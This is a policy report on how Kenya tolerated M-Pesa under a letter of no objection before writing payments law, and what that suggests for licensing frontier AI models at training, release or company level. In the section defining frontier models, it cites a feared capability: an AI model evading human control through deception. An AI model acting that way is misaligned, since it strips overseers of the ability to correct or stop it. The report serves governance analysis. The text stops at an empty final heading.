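# What Permissive Regulation of Mobile Money Teaches About Licensing Frontier AI Models

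## How mobile money works, and what licensing an AI model would mean

Mobile money is electronic value that people keep in a phone account. They buy it with cash at a local shop, send it by phone and turn it back into cash at another shop, usually without opening a bank account. U4's *What are AML/CFT risks of mobile money services*, a briefing from an anti-corruption research centre, cites phone industry figures of about 108 billion transactions in 2024, worth over 1.68 trillion US dollars. About 80 billion of those transactions were in sub-Saharan Africa. In several countries, mobile money started before there was a law covering it. Kenya's central bank, for example, let M-Pesa start in 2007 with a letter instead of a licence.

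Regulators of mobile money had to decide whether to let it operate before they knew how to supervise it. Governments now face a similar decision about the most capable AI models, again with few staff who understand the system and few settled ways of testing it. The right decision depends largely on how the system works and what form the permission takes.

### One payment, step by step

A worker in Nairobi who wants to send 1,000 shillings to a relative in a village needs an account. To get one, she goes to an agent, a shop or kiosk that swaps cash for electronic value and back. Agents are ordinary businesses; Vodafone's *What is M-PESA?* mentions barbers, butchers and bakers. She shows identification, and the agent opens the account under her phone number.

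She then hands over 1,000 shillings in notes, and the agent transfers 1,000 of electronic value from the shop's account to hers. The shop bought its electronic value beforehand, and the agent manages it much like other stock, as VoxDev's *Mobile Money* explains. On her phone, she enters the relative's number, the amount and her PIN. The operator's computer lowers her balance and raises the relative's, and both get a text message. The relative walks to an agent in the village, transfers the 1,000 to that agent's account and leaves with notes. The operator pays the agent a fee for each swap of cash and electronic value, according to PYMNTS's *Mobile Payments go Viral*.

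The worker's banknotes are still in the Nairobi agent's till. The money that backs the electronic value is in a trust account, a pooled bank account that holds customers' cash separately from the operator's own money. Its balance equals the electronic value in circulation. The agents paid into this account when they bought their stock of electronic value. The table tracks the payment, using invented opening balances and assuming no fees.

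| Moment | Worker's account | Relative's account | Nairobi agent: electronic / cash | Village agent: electronic / cash | Trust account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 5,000 / 2,000 | 3,000 / 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Worker pays in | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Worker sends | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Relative cashes out | 0 | 0 | 4,000 / 3,000 | 4,000 / 3,000 | 8,000 |

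The four electronic balances add up to 8,000 in every row, but the Nairobi shop now has more cash and less electronic value, and the village shop has the reverse. After enough payments in the same direction, the Nairobi agent has no electronic value left to sell and the village agent has no notes to pay out. The Nairobi agent then takes notes to the bank, pays them into the trust account and receives new electronic value, while the village agent gives up electronic value and draws cash. The trust account changes only at this point, by the same amount as the value in circulation. Keeping thousands of small shops supplied with both cash and electronic value is the hard daily work of the business.

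### Why this is not a bank deposit

The worker's 1,000 shillings differ from a bank deposit, though people call both deposits. A bank borrows from its depositors, lends out most of the money and keeps the rest available for withdrawals. If its borrowers fail to repay, or its depositors all withdraw on the same day, the bank can be left unable to pay. Capital rules, bank inspections and deposit insurance exist largely because of this risk.

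An operator that makes no loans does not run these risks, because every shilling of electronic value is backed by a shilling of customers' money. *10 things you thought you knew about M-PESA*, from CGAP, a research body on financial services for the poor, explains that in Kenya the operator, the phone company Safaricom, cannot touch the pooled money, and its creditors could not claim that money if it went bankrupt. The World Bank's *Key Considerations in DFS Regulation and Licensing* says more generally that issuers of electronic money can usually offer payments but not loans, and that they have a duty to keep other people's funds safe.

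The argument applies better to the operator than to the money, because the pooled cash sits in commercial banks, which do lend. If one of those banks failed, the trust alone would not cover customers' losses. To limit that risk, the operator spreads the money across several banks that already have a supervisor. In effect, customers bear the risk of a regulated bank failing instead of a phone company failing.

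An official who has never seen such a system can still check for its largest danger, that the customers' money is gone, by comparing the balance of the trust account with the total electronic value. The official does not need to understand the software, but must be able to trust both figures.

The comparison will not reveal a dishonest agent, a system failure or money laundering. U4 reports few well-documented cases of laundering through mobile money and notes that most analyses of the risk are hypothetical. Its briefing also cites an assessment in which mobile money is less risky than cash on anonymity, elusiveness and poor oversight, and riskier only on speed.

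A phone company that moves money is also partly the responsibility of the telecoms regulator and partly that of the central bank, and the World Bank advises governments to divide the work between them explicitly. Some countries avoid the problem with bank-led rules, which allow only banks to run mobile money services. Phone companies nonetheless lead nearly two-thirds of the services in sub-Saharan Africa and in the Middle East and North Africa, according to U4.

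### From prohibition to silence

A regulator can ban a new system, as China did with initial coin offerings, the sale of new digital tokens to the public. It can require a licence, a legal permission that a firm must hold before it starts and that the regulator can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. It can require only registration, in which case the firm files its name and details and may start without an official assessing whether it is fit to operate. It can issue a letter of no objection, stating that it will not stop an unlicensed service, often subject to conditions. Or it can say nothing, which leaves the firm unsure whether the regulator will intervene later.

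Licensing places the heaviest demands on the regulator. Under the World Bank's guidance, a supervisor should grant a licence only when it is satisfied on every point it has examined; a complete application is not enough. To do this, the supervisor has to know which points to examine. If nobody has run such a system before, an honest official may be unable to meet the standard, and must then either refuse the licence or approve it without understanding the system.

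A regulator can avoid this problem by issuing a letter of no objection, which does not vouch for the system. It can still ask the operator in exchange for separate accounts, limits on amounts, and regular data reports, known as returns. A regulator that says nothing also avoids vouching for the system, but it sets no conditions and receives no data.

This report uses "provisional tolerance" to mean letting a system operate under conditions before a law for it exists, with the intention of writing one. Financial regulators call the combination of provisional tolerance, monitoring and later rules "test and learn". The World Bank accepts temporary arrangements of this general kind if they are limited and the authority tells the industry what the final arrangement will be. An open-ended letter would not meet those requirements, because the firm cannot know what it will have to comply with and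 the regulator has no deadline for deciding.

An instrument's name can be a poor guide to how strict it is. A licence on easy terms may constrain a firm less than a letter with strict conditions, and a prohibition that nobody enforces has nearly the same effect as regulatory silence. All of these instruments depend on the regulator's oversight capacity, meaning the legal powers, staff, data and tests that it needs to notice harm and stop it. A licensing law can supply the powers, but the staff, data and tests require money and time, and some of this capacity can be built only by observing a running system.

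### What a licence for an AI model could attach to

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that "general-purpose" refers to the range of tasks a model performs and "frontier" to its capability relative to its contemporaries. The boundary therefore moves as more capable models appear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report published in November 2026, sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and adds that the tools and permissions people give a model also shift the boundary.

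In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead define frontier models by their potential danger. These are highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities. They concede that the definition is too imprecise for a legal text.

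Over time, these definitions stop covering the same models. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer at the frontier, but it can do the same harm as before. A licensing authority would have to decide whether to license models based on how they rank against others or on how much harm they can do.

A licensing regime would also need a way to measure models. A common proxy for capability is the amount of computation used in training, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this proxy becomes less reliable over time. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering.

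Supposing the definition settled, a licence could attach to the training of a model, to its release or to the company that makes it.

The most familiar design requires a company to get a license before it releases a model. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to the rule that a drug company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. Officials can examine the finished model, but by then someone may have stolen or leaked it, or the company's own staff may have used it for months. A release license also wouldn't cover models that a company never intends to offer to the public.

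A licence for training would close that gap, and there are precedents, such as the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. But the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine during training. The regulator would therefore mostly check the developer's precautions, such as whether it guards its models against theft or assesses the risks before a training run.

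Licensing the company avoids having to define the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to cover large developers, which a law could identify by their yearly spending on AI research. They estimate that there are five to ten such firms in the United States. They leave open how strict the duties should be, so their argument doesn't establish that those firms should need licences. Licensing a company also gives the public little information about its next model. Money transfer rules already apply to companies in roughly this way. The World Bank notes that even where the rules describe an activity, the provider must meet them as a legal entity.

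Regulators can combine these. In American aviation, a manufacturer needs one certificate for the design of an aircraft and another for building copies of it, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). A developer can copy a finished AI model at almost no cost, so a similar system for AI would deal almost entirely with the design.

Pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before the public gets it, is broader than licensing. It becomes a licence in effect when the developer cannot release the model without a favourable result.

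### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the regulator's difficulty in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if somebody knows that it has or will have them, and if the technology can be changed to avoid them. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, control is possible, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify controlling the technology. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

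Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design and use, but no one could have foreseen the smog, the lead in petrol or how social life would be reorganised around it. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but other technologies had developed around the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and it meant that changing the car required changing those technologies too.

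Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict better. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and cheaply and undo at small cost. This requires monitoring, which he described as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* observes that later writers cite the dilemma far more readily than they engage with these remedies. It also lists what he thought makes a technology slow to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

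A conditional letter looks like the kind of decision Collingridge recommended, one that can be corrected later. It stays correctable only while the regulator reads the provider's reports and could still accept the consequences of stopping the service. Stopping it does more harm as more families come to depend on their phones for money.

Croy has a serious objection to the remedy. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and early on nobody can say how much to spend because nobody can foresee the harm. A government in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution that it did not expect. Croy concludes that the advice works only if people can predict some of the effects, and that they usually can: the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add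 that Collingridge never specified what counts as early or late. They also warn that his criteria, if taken seriously, could end the development of new technologies.

Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but affects some technologies more than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of regulation, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, each of which can be strong or weak. When a new technology causes a familiar harm, such as a novel factory emitting a known pollutant, regulators know what to look for from the start. In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of the rare disasters was poor, but control was strong because competent operators ran standardised systems with layers of safeguards. The article acknowledges that a few decades without catastrophe may be too short to prove that such risks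 are well managed. Its hard cases include technologies so diffuse that people struggle to define them, such as artificial intelligence.

On this scheme, mobile money looks like a new technology with a familiar risk, since custodians have long lost or stolen other people's money. Frontier models are harder to classify. Comparing two balances would not reveal the capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues fear, so knowledge is weak. Control is stronger than the label "diffuse" implies as long as a few companies keep the models on their own computers, but it weakens sharply once others have copies.

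## Kenya 2006–2009: a letter instead of a licence

M-Pesa began as a way to repay small loans. Vodafone, the British phone company that part-owned Safaricom, funded it with the UK government's development department. The pilot started in October 2005 with eight agents and almost 500 borrowers from a microfinance lender, according to *M-PESA* (2007) by Hughes and Lonie, who ran the project for Vodafone. The borrowers quickly found other uses. They paid each other, businesses left their takings in the system overnight, and travellers deposited cash before a journey and withdrew it when they arrived. The lender struggled to match the electronic records to its own books. Vodafone and Safaricom dropped the loans and planned a national service for sending money home.

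The central bank had allowed the pilot. It recalled in a newspaper statement that the project's commercial bank had asked for approval, and that officials had agreed after reviewing the product (Central Bank of Kenya, 2009). Hughes and Lonie remember that the central bank showed little interest at that stage because the numbers and the risk were so small. Both would be larger in a national launch.

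*Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) is the fullest account of what happened next. It is a case study published by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks. Consultants wrote it in close collaboration with the Central Bank of Kenya, and it focuses on Gerald Nyaoma, the official responsible for overseeing M-Pesa. It is therefore good evidence for the dates and for what the officials were thinking, but weaker evidence that they judged well.

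### Six months of questions

Safaricom approached the central bank in August 2006. Two months earlier, officials had learned from a national survey that only 19 per cent of Kenyans had a bank account and that 38 per cent used no financial service, formal or informal. The central bank wanted to change this, so it had its own reason to let M-Pesa go ahead.

The central bank asked for more information in September, and in December Safaricom sent a detailed plan for managing the risks. Staff from the bank's supervision, legal, payments and research departments watched a demonstration and questioned the project team. Hughes and Lonie were impressed by how fast the questions went from basic to "insightful and quite tricky". The officials were learning how the system worked mostly from the company that wanted their approval.

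Regulators worried that M-Pesa might be a banking business, which would need a banking licence, that criminals might use it to launder money, and that the technology might fail.

To guard against money laundering, the officials relied mainly on the system's design, which flagged suspicious transactions and recorded every payment electronically. They were also reassured that a scandal would damage Vodafone's reputation. They had few legal controls to rely on. Nyaoma (2010), in *Mobile Payments Regulatory Framework Perspectives in Kenya*, told a workshop in Lagos that Kenya's laundering controls had covered only banks and that a broader Act received assent on 31 December 2009.

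In practice, much depended on whether the shopkeepers who served as agents checked customers' identity cards. *Mobile Money: The Economics of M-PESA* (Jack and Suri, 2011) reports on a household survey conducted in September 2008 and repeated in 2009. In the first round, 77 per cent of users said their nearest agent had asked for identification. The figure was 95 per cent a year later, when the question covered each user's last two transactions. So this control had a sizeable gap for at least the first eighteen months.

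The officials relied on Consult Hyperion, an electronic payments firm, to assess the technology. It examined the encryption on the SIM card, the security of the servers, the backups and the reporting tools, and M-Pesa passed every test. The case study also describes Consult Hyperion as the developer of the software. This is probably a mistake, since Hughes and Lonie name a different British company, Sagentia, as the builder, as does Sagentia Innovation's *Vodafone M-PESA*. But Hughes and Lonie add that the project hired consultants from electronic banking to audit the pilot, then redesigned the agents' phone menus on their advice. If those consultants were Consult Hyperion, the firm was assessing a system it had helped to shape, for a client that wanted to launch it. The case study mentions no technical tests by the central bank's own staff.

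### Why the lawyers decided it was not banking

Kenya's Banking Act defined banking business by three activities: taking deposits from the public repayable on demand, after a fixed period or after notice; taking money on current account and paying cheques; and lending or investing that money at one's own risk. In January 2007 the central bank's in-house counsel concluded that M-Pesa was not banking business.

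1. Customers exchanged cash for electronic value and kept control of that value throughout. Agents paid for their stock of value in advance, so neither customers nor Safaricom took on credit risk.
2. Nobody would lend out the money in the trust account, and Safaricom could not use it to fund its business.
3. Customers would earn no interest, and Safaricom would receive none on the pooled money.

The lack of lending, the main difference from a bank, is the most persuasive of these. The lack of interest is much less persuasive. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Muthiora, 2015), a history published by the phone operators' trade body GSMA, quotes the Act's definition of a deposit, which covers money that will be repaid "with or without interest or a premium". The Act also reserved any deposit-taking for licensed institutions, so avoiding lending was not enough for Safaricom. The opinion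 therefore depended on its first argument, that a customer who hands over cash is buying something rather than depositing money for later repayment.

That argument is weak, because any customer could turn the value back into cash on demand, provided the agent had enough cash. CGAP later said that taking the public's money, even just to make payments, is "uncomfortably close" to accepting deposits, and that this is one reason many regulators refuse to let phone companies do it. A Kenyan judge could have agreed with those regulators. Counsel had also heard the applicant's full case, since the project team had submitted its own formal legal opinion.

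If M-Pesa was not banking, it was unclear whether it needed permission from anyone. Since 2003 the Central Bank Act had given the central bank a general mandate to promote efficient payment systems, but nobody had tested whether this covered companies that were not banks. The central bank had drafted a payments bill to settle the point, but Parliament gave it low priority, and it had not entered the legislative process by late 2008. (A law followed years later.) In January 2010 Nyaoma's slides still stated that the central bank had "no direct authority to regulate" mobile payments.

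Kenya's legal tradition helped Safaricom. David Porteous, a consultant who rated four countries' rules in GSMA's *MMU Quarterly Update* (March 2009), points out that common-law countries such as Kenya presume that whatever the law does not prohibit is allowed, while civil-law countries presume the reverse. Once counsel decided that M-Pesa was not banking, Safaricom could arguably have launched it without asking permission.

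### The letter

The central bank's managers reached much the same conclusion. Because they had no clear authority over transfers by non-banks, they decided not to interfere. At first they meant only to tell Safaricom that the payments law would apply to M-Pesa once Parliament passed it. Safaricom wanted more certainty than that, given how much Vodafone had invested, and pressed for it. In February 2007 the acting governor agreed to issue a short letter of no objection. The central bank would allow the launch on conditions that included the following:

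- Safaricom takes appropriate measures to protect customers against fraud, loss of money, loss of privacy and poor service.
- The system has adequate measures against money laundering.
- Safaricom keeps proper records and gives them to the authorities in whatever format they require from time to time.
- M-Pesa observes all existing laws on its relationship with agents and customers.

Safaricom launched the service ten days after the letter arrived, and the ministers of finance and communications came to the event.

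These conditions are loose, with no limit on amounts, no expiry date, no penalty and no mention of the trust account. The fourth only repeats that the law applies. Because the conditions used the words "appropriate" and "adequate", it was up to Safaricom to propose the standard and up to the central bank to object. The condition on records was the most valuable to an inexperienced regulator, because it let officials ask for new data as they learned what they needed.

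Muthiora describes a stricter letter, with "a full set of prudential and market conduct rules". The case study is the better guide because it was written five years earlier and lists actual conditions, though perhaps not all of them. Muthiora's history has a foreword by Njuguna Ndung'u, then the central bank's governor, so it is no more independent than the case study.

In 2009 the central bank called its handling of M-Pesa "a pragmatic approach". Ndung'u (2018), in lecture slides from after he left office, called it "test and learn". The later name suggests more of a plan than the case study describes. The officials intended from the start to bring M-Pesa under a future law, so their approach was provisional tolerance in the sense used here, but they wrote the letter because the company asked for one.

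### What held Safaricom in check

Most of the practical controls came from outside the four listed conditions, and the trust account mattered most. The Ministry of Finance (2009) later published the main terms of the trust deed, which legally required electronic value to be fully backed. Safaricom agreed to issue new value only after the trustee who held the money had received the same amount in cash.

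The central bank had reviewed the deed, and although its powers over payments were doubtful, it could use its firm powers over banking to help enforce the arrangement. If Safaricom had started lending from the pool, the legal opinion would no longer have protected it, and it would have been running a bank without a licence. The pool was also held at the Commercial Bank of Africa, which the central bank supervised. In its 2009 statement, the central bank explained that it dealt with phone companies only through the commercial banks they worked with.

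Jack and Suri are less reassuring about the account, which they describe as much like an ordinary current account, with no restrictions on Safaricom's access and no duty to give notice before a large withdrawal. The Ministry of Finance maintained that the money was not under Safaricom's control at all. Both may be right if the deed forbade Safaricom to misuse the money but nothing at the bank would have stopped a withdrawal. Kenya also did not require the commercial bank to hold special reserves against the pool, whereas the Philippines required reserves equal to the full value of such balances. Safaricom at first kept the entire pool in one bank, and the money was spread across several only later.

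The second control capped the amount a customer could move at 35,000 shillings (about 450 US dollars) per transaction and 50,000 per day. This limited how much a thief could take from one account and made it tedious to launder large sums through the service.

Safaricom also sent the central bank monthly reports on the system's volume and use, starting in June 2007, three months after the launch. The bank's officials met the M-Pesa team regularly and kept in touch with the Communications Commission, which licensed Safaricom as a phone company and left the financial questions to the central bank.

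Safaricom sought approval before it added each new service. It had launched with only cash deposits and withdrawals, transfers between people, and airtime purchases. In 2008 it added bulk salary payments and accounts that let schools collect fees, and in October of that year it asked to let customers pay for goods. Transfers from abroad took longest. Safaricom briefed the central bank about them in April 2007, ran a pilot with the United Kingdom in 2008, and held the official launch in October 2009, where the governor gave a speech (Ndung'u (2009), *Money transfer services*). None of the four listed conditions required Safaricom to ask, but it depended on a letter that the central bank could presumably withdraw, so it had good reason to maintain the relationship. As a result, officials could judge one addition at a time, with returns from the earlier services available to them.

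### Five million customers, small sums

M-Pesa had 175,000 customers and 577 agents in June 2007. It reached 2.5 million active customers in May 2008, 4 million in September and over 5 million by the end of that year, more than all of Kenya's banks combined.

Agents could not keep up with demand at first. The number of customers per agent rose from about 300 in June 2007 to about 950 in September 2008. In Jack and Suri's first survey, a fifth of users had experienced a delay in withdrawing money, usually because the agent had run out of cash. Most of those users got their money within a day.

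The small size of the sums was the central bank's main reassurance. The case study compares Kenya's payment systems in 2008. The average payments in the last column are calculated from the study's totals.

| Payment system, 2008 | Value moved (billion shillings) | Number of transactions | Average payment (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-value transfers between banks | 19,061 | 298,246 | 63,900,000 |
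| Clearing house (cheques) | 3,746 | 16.3 million | 230,000 |
| Cash machines | 382 | 77.9 million | 4,900 |
| M-Pesa | 167 | 62.7 million | 2,700 |

M-Pesa carried less than 1 per cent of the value in the table, so its collapse could hardly have brought down the banking system. The amount customers could lose at any one moment was smaller still, because most withdrew their money soon after receiving it. The Paypers' *M-Pesa reaches 5 million subscribers but faces regulating issues* cites a press estimate of about 400 million shillings in the pool. The Ministry of Finance put the average left in the system at 203 shillings per customer in August 2008, which implies roughly 800 million for 4 million customers. Both figures are below half a per cent of the money that passed through M-Pesa in the year.

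These comparisons measure the danger to the financial system. They are a poor measure of the danger to M-Pesa's users, who made 40 per cent of all the transactions in the table. In the September 2008 survey, 85 per cent of users expected a large negative effect on their lives if M-Pesa closed. So only eighteen months after the launch, M-Pesa was entrenched in Collingridge's sense, because the central bank could no longer withdraw its letter without hurting millions of people.

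The sums also grew quickly. The *Daily Nation* (January 2010) reported central bank figures of 61.1 billion shillings for the year to June 2008 and 318.4 billion for the following year, a fivefold rise, though the second figure includes a rival service that had started in early 2009. An official who had accepted the risk because so little money was involved would have had to reconsider every few months.

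### The minister's audit

Kenya's commercial banks had been complaining since mid-2008 that Safaricom was doing banking business without the regulatory burden that banks carried. Safaricom could take in cash through shops and kiosks, which the law did not let banks do. Some banks with many rural branches also had to supply those branches with extra notes because M-Pesa agents came there for cash. Kenyans were also nervous because a pyramid scheme had recently collapsed.

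On 9 December 2008 the *Daily Nation* reported that John Michuki, the acting finance minister, had ordered the central bank to audit M-Pesa. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he said. The governor phoned Nyaoma to ask how he planned to respond and protect the central bank's reputation.

Nyaoma's team gathered what it already had: the legal opinion, Consult Hyperion's assessment, the returns, the notes of its meetings with Safaricom and the new household survey. The critics had seen neither the opinion nor the assessment, and the survey was unpublished. For nearly two years the central bank had been supervising M-Pesa more closely than the public could tell, and this secrecy helped cause the row.

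The Treasury published the findings, dated 24 January 2009, less than seven weeks after the minister's order. It declared M-Pesa safe and reliable. But the central bank had audited a service it had itself approved, and some of the reasoning was weak. The Treasury called the operational risks "minimal if not non existent", arguing that Vodafone was a reputable multinational with its own research and development. According to Muthiora, a daily reconciliation matched the balance of the trust account to the total electronic value in circulation, but the Treasury gave neither figure, so outsiders could not compare them.

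The survey was less conclusive than the central bank's accounts suggest. Both the case study and Nyaoma's slides describe it as a survey of 3,000 M-Pesa users, of whom more than 80 per cent were happy with the service or would be worse off without it. Jack and Suri, who conducted it, report that they interviewed 3,000 randomly chosen households, whether or not anyone there used M-Pesa. Among the 2,016 households they interviewed again in 2009, 43 per cent had included a user in the first round, after weighting. About nine in ten users rated their happiness with M-Pesa at 8 or more out of 10. These ratings are fair evidence that agents paid out and that fraud was uncommon, but they are no evidence about the trust account, because customers would have been just as happy with half the money in it missing, so long as the agents kept paying.

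Many people evidently also kept money in M-Pesa as they might in a bank, but for short periods and in small amounts. In the case study, 21 per cent of users surveyed said that they stored money in it. Jack and Suri found that 76 per cent of user households saved on M-Pesa, but they counted households instead of individuals and included any cash that stayed there for more than 24 hours. Of 4 million accounts, about 60,000 had been inactive for more than 30 days, and these held 1,468 shillings on average, or some 88 million shillings in total.

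The central bank asked for that analysis of idle balances only after pressure from a hostile minister and a banking lobby. It also began to request information on how Safaricom handled complaints, and to compare the total value of M-Pesa with that of the large-value system. All three then became part of its routine supervision. Muthiora lists reports on idle balances among the measures in place from the beginning, but the case study, published about a year after the audit, says the original review had not covered these areas. So for 21 months the officials had not systematically checked how long customers left money in the system or what they complained about, although the condition on records allowed them to ask for both at any time.

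### Zain's complaint

Kenya's second phone company, Zain, launched a money transfer service called Sokotele in 2007. It failed, and Zain applied to launch a new one called Zap. The central bank received its application in October 2008. By January 2009 Zain was complaining publicly about the delay, and it claimed that the central bank favoured Safaricom because of Safaricom's large market share.

The dates do not support the charge of slowness. Safaricom had waited about six months, from August 2006 to February 2007. Zap launched on 18 February 2009, as PR Newswire reported, roughly four months after the application. Arguably, a second, very similar service should have needed far less study than the first. The central bank replied that it had raised specific problems and was still waiting for answers.

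Zain had a better case on who had to apply, and to whom. On 26 January 2009 the Central Bank of Kenya (2009) announced that it did not regulate phone companies such as Zain and had "no direct relationship whatsoever" with it. The applicant was a commercial bank working with Zain, so officials were reviewing the product under the Banking Act. Yet two years earlier the central bank had sent its letter of no objection to Safaricom, a phone company. And two days before the announcement, the Treasury had assured Kenyans that the central bank oversaw M-Pesa. A competitor could not have told from these statements whether to apply in its own name or through a bank, or which rules it would face.

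Porteous scored countries on openness (how free new kinds of service were to start) and certainty (how clearly a company could foresee the rules over time). Kenya scored well on openness but lower than India, South Africa and the Philippines on certainty. He thought this combination was risky once a service had outgrown its pilot, and noted that M-Pesa was already operating on a system-wide scale under a letter.

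The central bank became more consistent. According to Muthiora, it used the Safaricom letter as a template for the other phone companies that applied, including Essar, whose service it approved in July 2009. By then M-Pesa had been signing up customers for more than two years, and a newcomer approved on the same terms started with no customers.

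## Kenya 2009–2026: how the law caught up with M-Pesa

The central bank already had a draft payments bill when M-Pesa launched in March 2007, and it expected the letter to Safaricom to serve only until Parliament passed the bill. The Act received assent more than four years later, on 2 December 2011, and took effect on 24 March 2014, according to Kenya Law's *National Payment System Act* (2011). The central bank could not use its powers under the Act until then, seven years after the launch, although Muthiora dates its new authority to 2012. Detailed regulations came out in August 2014 and gave existing providers six months to comply. Safaricom therefore ran M-Pesa for almost eight years before it had to meet a full set of written rules.

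Kenya legislated faster on two narrower matters. A money laundering Act passed in 2009 placed reporting duties on mobile money operators, and that year's Finance Act let banks serve customers through agents, which the banks had lobbied hard for. The payments law probably had no comparable lobby, since Safaricom could already operate under its letter and its rivals had received letters on the same terms.

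### What the Act added

The Act defined a payment service provider as anyone who sends, receives, stores or processes payments through an electronic system, so the central bank's authority over M-Pesa no longer depended on whether the service counted as banking.

Every such provider now needs the central bank's authorisation before it starts business, and operating without it is a crime. An authorisation lasts twelve months, and the central bank can add or change conditions during that time. The 2007 letter had no expiry date, so it stayed in force unless officials intervened. Under the Act, the company must reapply each year, although its old authorisation continues if the central bank is slow to decide.

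The Act also gave officials powers to intervene in a service already operating. They can order anyone involved in a payment system to stop a practice or correct it. They can demand information in whatever form they choose, so Safaricom's monthly returns, previously a condition of a letter, became a legal duty. They can suspend or revoke an authorisation after fourteen days' notice, and ban a payment instrument if it harms the payment system or the public interest.

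A company that ignored an order faced a fine of at most 500,000 shillings, less than 6,000 US dollars at the time. The same offence also carried up to three years in prison, which would be a stronger deterrent to a director than the fine would be to Safaricom.

The Act also allows the central bank to designate the most important systems. It can do so if a system's failure could spread to others, or simply to protect the public. The bank must then audit and inspect the system, and no change to the system's rules takes effect without the bank's approval.

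### The regulations of August 2014

The Central Bank of Kenya's *National Payment System Regulations 2014* (2014) set the rules for daily business. According to Muthiora, many of these rules wrote down practices that had developed under the letters. For example, Safaricom had kept customers' money separate in a trust account under a private deed. The regulations required every provider to do the same, and to keep the balance at or above what customers were owed.

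Other rules closed gaps in the early supervision of M-Pesa. From 2014, providers had to report complaints, fraud, security breaches and service interruptions every month. They also had to check customers' identity documents against a government database, whereas M-Pesa had relied on shopkeepers to look at customers' cards. The cap on a single transaction rose to 70,000 shillings, twice M-Pesa's original limit.

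The central bank probably could not have written rules this specific in 2006, when its staff were still learning from Safaricom how the system worked. The rules are the best evidence from Kenya that a regulator can build its capacity to oversee a service while tolerating it.

The monthly form includes the trust account's balance and how much each bank holds but, surprisingly, not the total electronic value in circulation, which the balance has to match. Small issuers must report that total under a separate list of requirements. For a large provider such as Safaricom, the central bank must get it from the yearly audited accounts or use its power to request it.

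The regulations did less to connect rival services. Providers had to use systems "capable of becoming interoperable", meaning that customers of one service could in principle pay customers of another, but agreements to connect services remained optional. This was deliberate, as the central bank's governor promised to promote "market-led interoperability" in his foreword to Muthiora's history.

### The Bill of 2026

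In September 2026 the Treasury and the central bank published a draft National Payment System Bill that would repeal the 2011 Act. They took comments until 9 October, according to Polity's *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul* (2026). At the start of December the Treasury still listed the Bill as a draft for public comment, and there is no sign that it has reached Parliament. The 2011 Act and the 2014 regulations therefore remain in force.

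| Subject | Regulations of 2014 | Draft Bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital of an issuer of electronic money | 20 million shillings | 250 million shillings |
| Interoperability | Systems capable of it; agreements optional | Interoperable systems; the central bank can order an agreement |
| Entry to premises | At any time | Without notice, with access to staff, computers and data |
| Removal of people | Any officer, employee or trustee | Top executives, if the firm breaks the law and gets into financial difficulty |
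| Customers' data | Confidential, with a few exceptions | The central bank can order sharing with licensed firms |

The 2014 regulations already contained versions of the rights to enter without notice and remove executives, which the Kenyan newspaper Business Daily describes as sweeping new powers. Putting these powers in an Act would mainly strengthen their legal basis. The 2011 Act requires audits and inspections only for designated systems and the issuers of designated payment instruments. It also allows an inspection after written notice when the central bank is considering a ban and, since a 2023 amendment, on-site inspections to enforce the money laundering rules. A company facing a surprise visit for any other reason could argue that the regulations went further than Parliament had allowed, but it could not argue this if the power were in an Act.

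The capital requirement for an ordinary issuer of electronic money would rise to twelve and a half times its previous level. Business Daily's *Payment firms capital raised up to Sh250m in new Treasury Bill* reports a fivefold increase, which is correct for issuers of designated payment instruments, who had to hold 50 million shillings.

For Safaricom, 250 million shillings would be a small sum. Kenyans moved 192.6 billion shillings into and out of mobile money in March 2014 alone, so 250 million was about an hour's business for the industry even then. The Bill sets lower amounts for some other kinds of firm. Capital FM's *Kenya* lists 50 million for companies that process payments for shops and 10 million for payment gateways. But a start-up that wanted to compete with M-Pesa by issuing its own electronic money would need the full 250 million, which could be prohibitive.

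The power to order interoperability would matter more for competition. The 2011 Act may have been enough even for this, since it allows directives on grounds that include the efficiency of a payment system and the public interest, but an explicit clause would make an order much harder to challenge. But the draft also requires companies to get the central bank's approval before they connect voluntarily, which the 2014 regulations did not.

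The data rule is also aimed at large providers. *Kenya's new payments bill could force banks to share customer data* (Abuya, 2026) reports that the central bank could make banks and payment providers share customers' data with licensed third parties. A competitor could then judge a customer by a payment history that only Safaricom holds today.

### Agents and accounts that rivals could not use

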